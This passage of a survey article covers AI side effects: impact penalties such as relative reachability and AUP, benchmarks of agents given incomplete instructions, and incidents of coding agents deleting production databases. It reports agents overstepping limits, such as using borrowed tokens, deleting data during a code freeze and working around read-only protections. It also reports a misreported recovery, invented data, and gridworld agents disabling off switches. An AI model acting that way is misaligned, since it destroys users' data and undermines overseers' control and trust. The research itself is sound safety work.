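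The method can't ask about a vase that isn't in the model. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) addresses this kind of gap by learning from users' feedback or altering the environment. Its example is an agent that pushes a box over a rug without knowing that this will dirty the rug. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that an answer about one feature gives no information about others, so a robot that learns not to move one box of china draws no conclusion about the next. The number of combinations to check can double with each relevant feature. The robot also needed a safe route to begin with. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, dropped that assumption and looked for a way to find a safe route, or prove there is none, with the fewest questions on average.

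### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A robot can also learn something from the reward it already has. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treated the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as a definition of it. Their method needs the stated reward, a model of the environment that the designer had in mind, and a range of possible true rewards. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in that environment:

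P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in the training environment)

The expected true reward is the average true reward a robot would get by following the stated reward. A larger *β* means more trust in the designer's skill. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose the designer wrote the reward with an empty room in mind. "Breaking a vase loses 10 points" and "vases don't matter" lead to the same behaviour there, so the stated reward is no evidence for one over the other. When the robot later meets a vase, it samples from the rewards that are still plausible and judges each step by the lowest score any of them gives it. One of the sampled rewards penalises breaking vases, so the robot goes round the vase.

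The experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. The designer expected only dirt, grass and targets, but 5% of the test terrain was lava. A robot that took the reward literally could drive into the lava, while one using inverse reward design tended to avoid it. Inverse reward design worked even when the robot had only 50 numerical sensor features for each square and no label for lava. It worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier trained on the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

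This caution applies to everything unfamiliar, including good things such as "a giant pot of gold", an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Their method also required rewards that are weighted sums of features, and it had to solve many planning problems. Its main assumption creates another weakness. If the training room had contained a vase, and the stated reward sent the robot through it, the method would treat this as evidence that the designer didn't mind, even if the designer had never thought about the vase.

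### Reading preferences from the room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm based on the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings. Its main input is a single observation of the room's state when the robot arrives. The robot considers what a person, Alice, might have been doing there beforehand, and finds the reward function that makes the observed state most probable. It then adds this function to the stated reward, using a weight to balance the two.

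As a rough example, suppose Alice has crossed the room 20 times, and someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on one crossing in ten. If Alice doesn't care, the vase survives with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If she is careful, it almost certainly survives. An intact vase is therefore about eight times as likely if she cares about it.

In the simplest test, the robot inferred a penalty for broken vases and walked round the vase. The method could also recognise changes that Alice wanted. In one test, a toy train was running and one of its two spare batteries was gone. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, so it used the other battery. A penalty on all change would have discouraged using the battery. In another test, the stated reward was zero, but the robot saw two apples in a basket and began picking more. Shah and colleagues weren't sure this was desirable,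 because a robot might do the job it had inferred instead of the one it was given.

The method failed when the vase was far from any route that Alice would have taken. Its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase. The method would also miss people's preference for oxygen in the air, because nobody put the oxygen there. The robot also had to know exactly how its world worked, and the researchers had to choose the features by hand.

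*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-coded features and known dynamics with learned ones. In a physics simulator, its algorithm reproduced a specific skill from a single state that a skilled performer had reached. This makes the idea more practical, though copying a skill is different from inferring what to leave alone.

### Incomplete instructions in 2026

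Researchers designed all three methods for robots that had no information about people beyond their inputs. Language-model agents have learned a lot about what people usually object to, and they can ask questions in ordinary English. Two benchmarks from 2026 tested how these agents handle incomplete instructions. Neither tested the older algorithms, but the results are relevant to the idea of having agents ask.

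Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, gave agents 48 practical tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory. Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. Five models worked in each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. These are some of the results, as percentages of runs:

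| Version of the task | Completed | Obeyed the intended constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Constraints vague | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Without the constraints, agents finished just as many tasks but almost always broke a rule they hadn't seen. Their 4.7% compliance rate isn't a fair measure of common sense, because an outsider could hardly have guessed some of the rules, such as those that put particular profiles or data sources off limits. Huang and colleagues' more informative estimate is of what would have happened if every agent that asked a question had then performed as it did with complete instructions. When the goal was missing, completion would have risen from 13.8% to 38.0%. When the constraints were missing, compliance would have risen only from 4.7% to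 9.4%. An agent can finish a task without noticing that a constraint is missing, whereas a missing goal can stop the work and so prompt a question.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 69 kinds of software operations task, such as deleting old branches of a code project. The study varied how clearly each instruction identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe and correct. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when little was at stake and in 64.0% when a mistake could affect shared or live systems.

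Zhang and colleagues' robot would have treated every candidate as locked and asked the user. The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but greater possible damage made little difference. They asked in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and harness. One small model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for questioning the user explains the difference. They recommend such a tool, and controls outside the model that block high-risk commands or require confirmation, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent noticing what the instruction left out.

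## Gridworlds and SafeLife: penalising an agent for its impact

A designer can also try to protect the vase without finding out what people want, by making change itself expensive. A general penalty on change aims at something like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding every omitted attribute constant, but without a list of the attributes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give its usual form. At each step the agent receives

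task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

The formula compares the actual state of the world with a *baseline* state, *d* measures the distance between them, and β is a weight. An *impact measure* is a particular choice of baseline and distance.

The penalty weight, β, must be high enough to prevent unnecessary damage but low enough to let the agent do its job. Krakovna and colleagues contrast an agent that could walk round a vase with one that must break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose each broken object adds 1 to the distance, the shortcut through the vase saves 2 points, and an omelette takes three eggs and earns 50. With β = 5, breaking the vase costs 5 points to save 2, so the agent walks round it. Breaking the eggs costs 15 points to earn 50, so the agent makes the omelette. Any weight between 2 and about 16.7 gives both results. However, the formula treats all broken objects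 alike, so the agent would also smash an heirloom to earn 50 points.

Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein made an early proposal of this kind in 2017. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes it as comparing a large number of variables with the values they would have had if the AI had done nothing. Leike and colleagues suspected that the results would depend heavily on the choice of variables.

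### The box in the corner

*AI Safety Gridworlds* also supplied a test that later researchers reused. A gridworld is a small board on which the agent occupies one square and moves to a neighbouring square at each step. In this test, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent can push the box down, which is quicker but leaves the box stuck in a corner, or push it to the right, which takes slightly longer but lets the agent push it back later.

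The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. Leike and colleagues kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that subtracted 5 points for leaving the box against a wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner. They trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to do well on the visible reward and ignored whether the box was stuck. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm had a mechanism for avoiding side effects. Real designers also leave out things they care about, though the researchers acknowledged that it might seem unfair to judge an agent by a score it can't see.

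### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, which works well if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld where things also change without the agent. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent can reach its own goal elsewhere just as fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

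Suppose the goal earns 50 points, and the agent loses 10 if the sushi is eaten in the actual world but not in the baseline, or the reverse:

| Baseline | Leave the sushi alone | Knock it off the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state (sushi uneaten) | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 |
| Inaction from the start (sushi eaten) | 50 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent gains 10 points by stopping the person from eating the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. The *inaction from the start* baseline removes this incentive because it compares the actual world with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the beginning, and in that world the person eats the sushi.

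This baseline causes trouble when the agent's job is to prevent something. In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, the vase would have broken at step 5, and each later step with the vase intact costs 1 point because the vase is broken in the baseline. If the agent rescues the vase and leaves it alone, it scores 50 − 15 = 35. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks three steps later than it would have, the agent scores 50 − 3 = 47. The agent therefore collects its reward and then lets the vase break, which is called *offsetting*.

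*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that avoids this, called *stepwise inaction*. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, taking everything the agent has already done as given. If the agent loses 1 point each time it changes what happens to the vase, the rescue scores 50 − 1 = 49. Putting the vase back would add a second penalty and lower the score to 48, so the agent leaves it where it is.

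A comparison immediately after each action would miss delayed damage, since a vase is still intact when the agent sets it on the belt. To detect such damage, the agent uses an *inaction rollout*. It predicts what will happen if it takes the action and then does nothing, and compares this with what will happen if it does nothing at all.

### Measuring the distance

The crudest distance measure counts how many variables differ between two states. It scores sliding a box along the floor and wedging it in a corner as equal changes, because each alters one position.

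*Unreachability* measures how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. If the agent needs *n* steps, the distance is 1 − γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, a change that takes five steps to undo has a distance of about 0.05. An irreversible change has a distance of 1, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. In the box gridworld, both pushes are irreversible. Even the push to the right is, because the agent can push the box back but then ends up on the other side of it. The penalty is the same either way, so the agent takes the quicker route and leaves the box in the corner. Krakovna and colleagues found that unreachability failed this test with all three baselines.

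They proposed *relative reachability*, which covers every state the agent might want to reach:

d = average over all states *s* of max(R(baseline, *s*) − R(actual, *s*), 0)

R(*x*, *s*) is the ease of reaching *s* from *x*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. For example, if we consider only two vases that nobody can mend, a room has four states: both vases intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. With both intact, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of them, so the distance is 2/4 = 0.5. After it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, so the distance is 3/4 = 0.75.

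The penalty now grows with each vase broken, though by less each time. In this simplified room, breaking *k* vases gives a distance of 1 − (½)ᵏ, so the eleventh vase adds less than 0.0005. But the measure does pass the box test. Pushing the box to the right makes fewer states unreachable than pushing it into the corner, which rules out every state with the box elsewhere, and the agent learned to push it right.

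The simplest version also avoids offsetting, even when the baseline is inaction from the start. Taking a vase off the belt is reversible, so it makes no state unreachable and there is no penalty to cancel. But this version also doesn't penalise any other reversible change, however inconvenient.

### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability requires a comparison between every pair of states, or 16,384 pairs for the 128 states of the robot's room. Turner and colleagues replaced the states with a modest number of other goals. Their method is called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), and it gives the agent this reward for taking action *a* in state *s*:

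R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

- R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward.
- Each *i* is an *auxiliary goal*, a reward function that the designer adds only to measure impact.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect for goal *i* if it took action *a* now and pursued goal *i* from then on.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing, so Qᵢ(s, ∅) supplies the stepwise baseline.
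- The vertical bars make gains in ability count as much as losses.
- The sum after the division sign rescales the penalty, since the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary.
- λ is the weight.

Suppose the robot is holding the box by the door, and the two auxiliary goals are to put flowers in the vase and to stand at the window. These are invented values for each goal:

| Auxiliary goal | Q after doing nothing | Q after crossing the middle | Q after going to the corner |
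|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Stand at the window | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Crossing the middle changes the values by 8 + 1 = 9, out of a total of 12. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is about 0.50. Going to the corner changes them by 1, for a penalty of about 0.06. Before the penalty, the straight route was worth only 0.081 more than the corner route, so the robot now takes the corner route, even if the extra step adds another small penalty.

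In this example the designer had to think of the flowers, which is nearly as much work as thinking of the vase. Surprisingly, random goals also worked in the 2019 experiments. Turner and colleagues created each goal by giving every state a random reward. They normally used 30 such goals, but five were enough in the box gridworld. They suggest that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. A wedged box makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer forgot.

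They also changed one part of AUP at a time to find out what each part contributed. "Yes" means that the agent behaved as intended in that gridworld:

| Version | Keeps box out of corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves off switch alone | Leaves rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP with rollouts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
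| Starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Inaction from the start | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Penalty for losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP without rollouts | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The off-switch gridworld shows why AUP penalises gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses. The agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. It can't achieve anything once it has shut down, so disabling the switch raises its ability to pursue almost every goal. If only losses were penalised, the agent could disable the switch without penalty. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making useful changes.

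Rollouts matter here too. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, at 1 point per step, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, only 1 point less, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. A rollout continues the inaction until the agent shuts down, so the comparison includes nearly the full loss from shutdown.

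### Future tasks and an open door

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tried to derive impact measures from a reason to care about side effects. Breaking a vase, for example, matters because someone may later want the agent to put flowers in it. Their agent therefore earns extra reward for staying able to do unknown future tasks, each of which is to reach a randomly chosen state.

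That reward alone would bring back interference, since an agent that saves the sushi can do more with it later. The method prevents this with an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. If the real agent needs *n* steps to finish a future task and the reference agent needs *n′*, the task is worth γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the reference agent could put flowers in the vase in 4 steps. The task is worth 0.66 to a real agent that needs 4 steps or fewer, 0.53 to one that needs 6, and nothing to one that has broken the vase. A task involving the sushi is worth nothing even to an agent that has saved it, because the reference agent has let the person eat it.

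This allowed a formal definition of interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, it could earn more from the extra reward by departing from the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, than by following it. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method gives no such incentive in a deterministic world, where it produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

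They had no practical solution for worlds with chance events. If a visitor knocks over the vase on 10% of days, the agent should let it happen on those days and leave the vase intact on the others. To do this, it must know whether the visitor would knock over the vase that day. Replaying the same random events with and without the agent is possible in a simulator but not in the real world.

The same paper argues against stepwise inaction, which Krakovna and colleagues had favoured earlier. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent loses 10 points for a broken vase and 1 for closing the door. Under stepwise inaction with rollouts, it loses the 10 points when it opens the door, whatever it does next. From then on, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so closing the door would only lose it another point.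 Under inaction from the start, the agent loses 10 points if it leaves the door open and 1 if it closes it, so it closes the door.

Closing the door is a desirable form of offsetting. To prevent undesirable offsetting, the 2020 paper relies on a better task reward, given for every step on which the vase is intact and not just for the rescue. This is reasonable for a vase, but it leaves part of the problem to the person writing the objective. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Krakovna also admitted that the baseline of inaction from the start makes less sense the longer an agent has been running. She didn't find any of the existing baselines satisfying.

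### SafeLife

Most of these gridworlds have a few dozen states and one side effect to avoid. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many neighbours are alive, so small disturbances can spread unpredictably. The agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells next to it, and earns points for making grey cells in marked places or removing red ones.

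The grid also contains green cells, which, like the vase, the task reward doesn't mention. The side-effect score is the distance between the final pattern of green cells and the pattern that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

The researchers compared five agents. Two learned from the task reward alone, using the standard algorithms PPO and DQN. A "naive" agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. The other two used AUP with different kinds of auxiliary goal.

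Assigning a random reward to each of billions of states would have made the auxiliary goals too hard to learn. For the main AUP agent, the researchers instead collected 100,000 steps of random wandering and trained a neural network to compress each view of the grid into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then usually trained on the task for 3.9 million steps while the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The other AUP agent used a random formula in place of the trained network.

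These are the main AUP agent's results compared with PPO's:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells, few green cells nearby | 27.8% | higher |
| Make grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| Make grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The 27.8% probably makes the method look better than it is. The researchers tuned their settings on that task, and when they reran it with other randomly generated levels, the same settings left just over half of PPO's side effects. They also tested the agents on the levels used in training. The 39% is more impressive because it comes from the most changeable task and they hadn't tuned the settings for it.

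The naive agent disturbed fewer green cells than AUP on two of the tasks but earned less reward. On the task with yellow cells, it usually earned no reward. Yellow cells kept appearing by themselves, so the world moved away from its starting state whatever the agent did, as in the sushi gridworld.

It isn't clear why a single, almost meaningless auxiliary goal worked so well. Four or eight goals gave poor results, although extra goals had helped in the small gridworlds. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty happened to guide the agent towards good strategies for the task, which would explain the higher rewards.

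Raising the final weight of the impact penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

### Objections and replies

In the AXRP interview, Krakovna suggested starting with the impact penalty's weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. She acknowledged that a designer who lowers it in large steps could skip past the safe range, and that nobody knew whether that range is wide in complex environments.

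A more basic objection is that these measures depend on how the agent represents the world. If a state includes the position of every air molecule, no agent can return to an earlier state. If the representation leaves out the vase, breaking it may not count as a change. Krakovna wanted the coarsest representation that still captures every difference people care about, and hoped that agents would learn suitable features while doing household tasks. This is plausible, but the measure then no longer works without information about human preferences.

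Krakovna accepted that conclusion and thought that no impact measure could be both useful and neutral about values. In an example of Armstrong's, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This is harmless if the water is ordinary but may matter if it is special, and only information about people's wishes distinguishes the two cases. An obvious objection is that a designer who has to learn people's preferences anyway might as well put them straight into the reward. Krakovna tentatively replied that a separate penalty for impact would make the reward function easier to understand.

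Chaotic environments pose another difficulty, because almost anything an agent does will eventually alter the weather somewhere. Penalising such butterfly effects creates odd incentives, but if the measure ignores them, an agent might exploit them. It might give somebody apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits because it has worked out that this will change how the person votes. Krakovna thought that agents probably shouldn't use butterfly effects even for good ends, since people couldn't follow the agents' reasoning, but she had no definition that would separate butterfly effects from other effects. The SafeLife results show that a penalty can help when disturbances spread unpredictably, at least on a small grid where the agent has no reason to exploit them.

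Some tasks are also supposed to have a large impact. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave the example of a cure for cancer. People would live longer and do things they otherwise wouldn't, and a penalty measured against a baseline of inaction from the start would count all of that as deviation. Weighting the penalty low enough to permit the cure would also permit comparable side effects. Krakovna suggested resetting the baseline once the agent finishes the task, though she called the idea "a bit hacky" and considered the problem open.

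Turner, who invented AUP, did not regard it as a solution to the larger dangers of AI. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he wrote that AUP reduces an agent's impact but that he had no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power. He also proved that, in many environments, most reward functions favour staying switched on and keeping options open. Turner estimated that, unless the field changed course, there was about a 70% chance that AI with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

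Krakovna worried that an impact measure might give designers a false sense of security and lead them to drop better safeguards. Still, she thought the research was worthwhile even if no advanced system ever used one, because it had clarified ideas such as interference, which any learned reward function would also have to get right.

### A version for language models

Language-model agents rarely have auxiliary goals whose values anyone can compute. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP by replacing those values with scores from other models. Several evaluators score each action the agent might take and a cautious alternative. The penalty is the sum of the differences.

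Their method also adjusts the weight as the agent works. The designer chooses a target rate of violations, α, and after each action the weight changes by η × (loss − α), where the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.15, a violation raises the weight by 0.085 and any other action lowers it by 0.015.

One test used a text adventure game whose players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for harm, honesty and similar concerns. Without a penalty, the agent committed violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5, about the same given the variation between runs. That is a cut in violations of about two-fifths, though Overman and Bayati call it halving. With a target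 of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5. The method also kept violations near the target in a coding test with a deliberately misbehaving agent, though the agent solved fewer problems.

This is good evidence that an AUP-style penalty can restrain a language model, but we learn little from it about whether random goals would protect a vase that nobody mentioned. The evaluators were told what to look for, and the cautious alternative was the action with the fewest ethical violations, so another model had to recognise violations first. The method also controls an average rate over many actions, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suitable for preventing very rare catastrophes.

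## Coding agents that delete data: side effects in language-model agents

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and often change databases, with little or no supervision between steps. Usually only its training, its written instructions and its account's permissions limit what it changes. Since 2025, several coding agents have destroyed data their users depended on.

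### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software startup community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary English. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted his live database. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at more than 1,200 records.

Lemkin had told the agent what he wanted, so it didn't have to guess. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the deletion happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

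According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin then asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent admitted it and wrote that it had "panicked". This answer is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the database, because the question already contained most of the answer and a language model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is correct. By Lemkin's account, the agent had also invented reports and user data. It told him that recovery was impossible, although The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covers database changes.

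Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* lists separate databases and safer rollbacks among the company's fixes. If the agent works on a test database and can't reach the live one, it can't delete the live data even if it ignores a code freeze, a protection that another instruction would not have given Lemkin.

### The PocketOS database

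A case from April 2026 is better documented because Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, published a long analysis. He was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes how the agent deleted the production database, which customers were using, and its backups with a single command.

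The agent was doing routine work in a test environment. According to Gizmochina, it ran into a mismatch between account credentials and didn't ask Crane about it. It found an access token in a separate file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to belong to the production database. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too, just as pulling Dennett's wagon out of the room also brought out the bomb. The outage lasted 30 hours. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the head of Railway, the cloud provider, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion.

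The agent could have avoided the deletion without knowing anything about Railway's backups. The mismatch and the need to borrow a token from somewhere else were both good reasons to stop and ask. It could also have checked what the volume contained before deleting it. But people had left it a token that could delete live data, and the provider ran the command without asking a person to confirm it.

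SmarterX's *An AI Agent Deleted a Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken. The PocketOS incident was therefore partly a failure to follow stated constraints. The agent probably also made a false prediction, since the test work did not require deleting the production database.

### Mistaken predictions and missing constraints

Two later cases look more like plain failures of prediction. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. A rule against touching live data does little to prevent this kind of error, because an agent that mistakes live data for test data can accept the rule and still wipe the database.

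In September 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the loss to junctions, a type of directory link. A junction makes a folder stored in one place appear inside another, so a program that empties the second folder without checking for links can delete files in the first. The two paths to the folder are aliases, like those in program verification.

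None of these four is a clear case of an agent violating an unstated constraint. Qu and colleagues constructed such a case as a test, casually asking agents to tidy a folder of five files: two pieces of junk, two project files and an old backup that held the only copy of some production credentials. The request didn't mention the backup. Three of the four products tested deleted it, much as Weld and Etzioni's imaginary softbot deleted papers that had no copy on tape.

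News reports are a poor guide to how common each kind of failure is. An agent that defies a direct order is more newsworthy than one that deletes a file while tidying up, and the file's owner may not notice the loss for months. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products, so it may have a commercial interest in emphasizing such damage. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks that agents completed safely.

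### The general constraint, written in words

Developers now write something close to Amodei and colleagues' "common-sense constraints" into the documents that describe how their models should behave.

The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists controlling side effects and "staying within bounds" among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes. The model should look for less disruptive methods that are easy to reverse, and should check with the user before causing significant side effects unless it already has permission. But OpenAI doesn't want the model to ask about everything. In an account of its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI explains that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

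Anthropic relies more on weighing considerations. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to consider how likely an action is to cause harm, how much difference its own involvement makes, and how severe and reversible the harm would be. They ask for special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Claude should also avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked, so unstated constraints count too. If Claude can't do a task within its limits, it may report that, which they consider much better than getting round a safeguard.

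Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, is more explicit about that last situation. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026), the draft puts human control ahead of finishing a task and requires a model to fail the task rather than work around the rules. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and later (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), and Microsoft is still asking for comments on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

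The PocketOS agent would have stopped under any of these provisions. OpenAI's calls for confirmation before a significant side effect, Anthropic's for caution before a deletion, and Microsoft's for accepting that the credentials didn't work. The differences matter more when nobody has stated a rule. A requirement to fail rather than break the rules doesn't protect the credentials backup in the untidy folder, because nobody wrote a rule against deleting it. Considering what the user would forbid if asked would protect it, but the model may fail to do this.

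All three documents rely on the model to recognise a side effect. This lets a few sentences cover files, databases and anything else, which no list could do. But an agent that mistakes a live database for a test one will see no reason to ask for confirmation. A model may also fail to follow a published rule. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude's behaviour may not always match their document. The PocketOS deletion happened three months after they published it.

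### Counting unrequested changes

Qu and colleagues tried to measure how often agents go too far on harmless tasks. They call an action "overeager" if the user didn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads something sensitive, such as a file of passwords. The term is a little broader than "side effect" because it includes reading sensitive data without changing anything.

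Each test contains a task and several traps, such as the credentials backup. A program checks the record of the run and reports whether the agent sprang any of them. To keep out useless tests, the researchers wrote three scripts that imitate a cautious, a moderate and an overeager agent. They accepted a test only if the cautious script sprang fewer traps than the overeager one, and if somebody could finish the task without springing any. They ended up with 500 tests and about 7,500 runs. These are the percentages of runs in which agents went too far, for the three models that they tried in all four products:

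| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask. This caution didn't obviously reduce the share of tasks completed. OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, though the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out.

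In a smaller experiment with 76 tests in Claude Code, Qu and colleagues gave agents each task twice, with and without a paragraph stating what they were allowed to do. Removing the paragraph raised the rate of overstepping from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6. So a stated limit usually worked, and a benchmark that states the limits will miss most of the problem. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when the researchers also varied the wording, the files and the number of distractions.

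The agents ran with their permission checks switched off, so the rates measure the agents' own restraint, not how the products would behave if a careful user set them up. When a person rechecked 50 runs, the checking program had missed nothing, but about a quarter of the runs it had flagged were false alarms, all from one type of test. The researchers had to list the traps in advance, so even with a better checker, the benchmark couldn't detect damage they didn't think of.

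### Continuing real sessions

Artificial tests have another weakness, which is that a capable model may realise it is in one and behave better than usual. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from 100 real coding sessions that people had made public. They cut each session off partway and had a second model continue it, playing the user and making up the results of commands. This second model steered the conversation towards one of three temptations. With three agents under test, that made 900 audits:

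| Behaviour | Audits in which it occurred, out of 100 for each model | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Used a colleague's credentials | 1 to 6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Edited files when the user had only asked questions | 6 to 31 | Kimi K3 |
| Tried to get past the protection on a read-only file | 87 to 94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |

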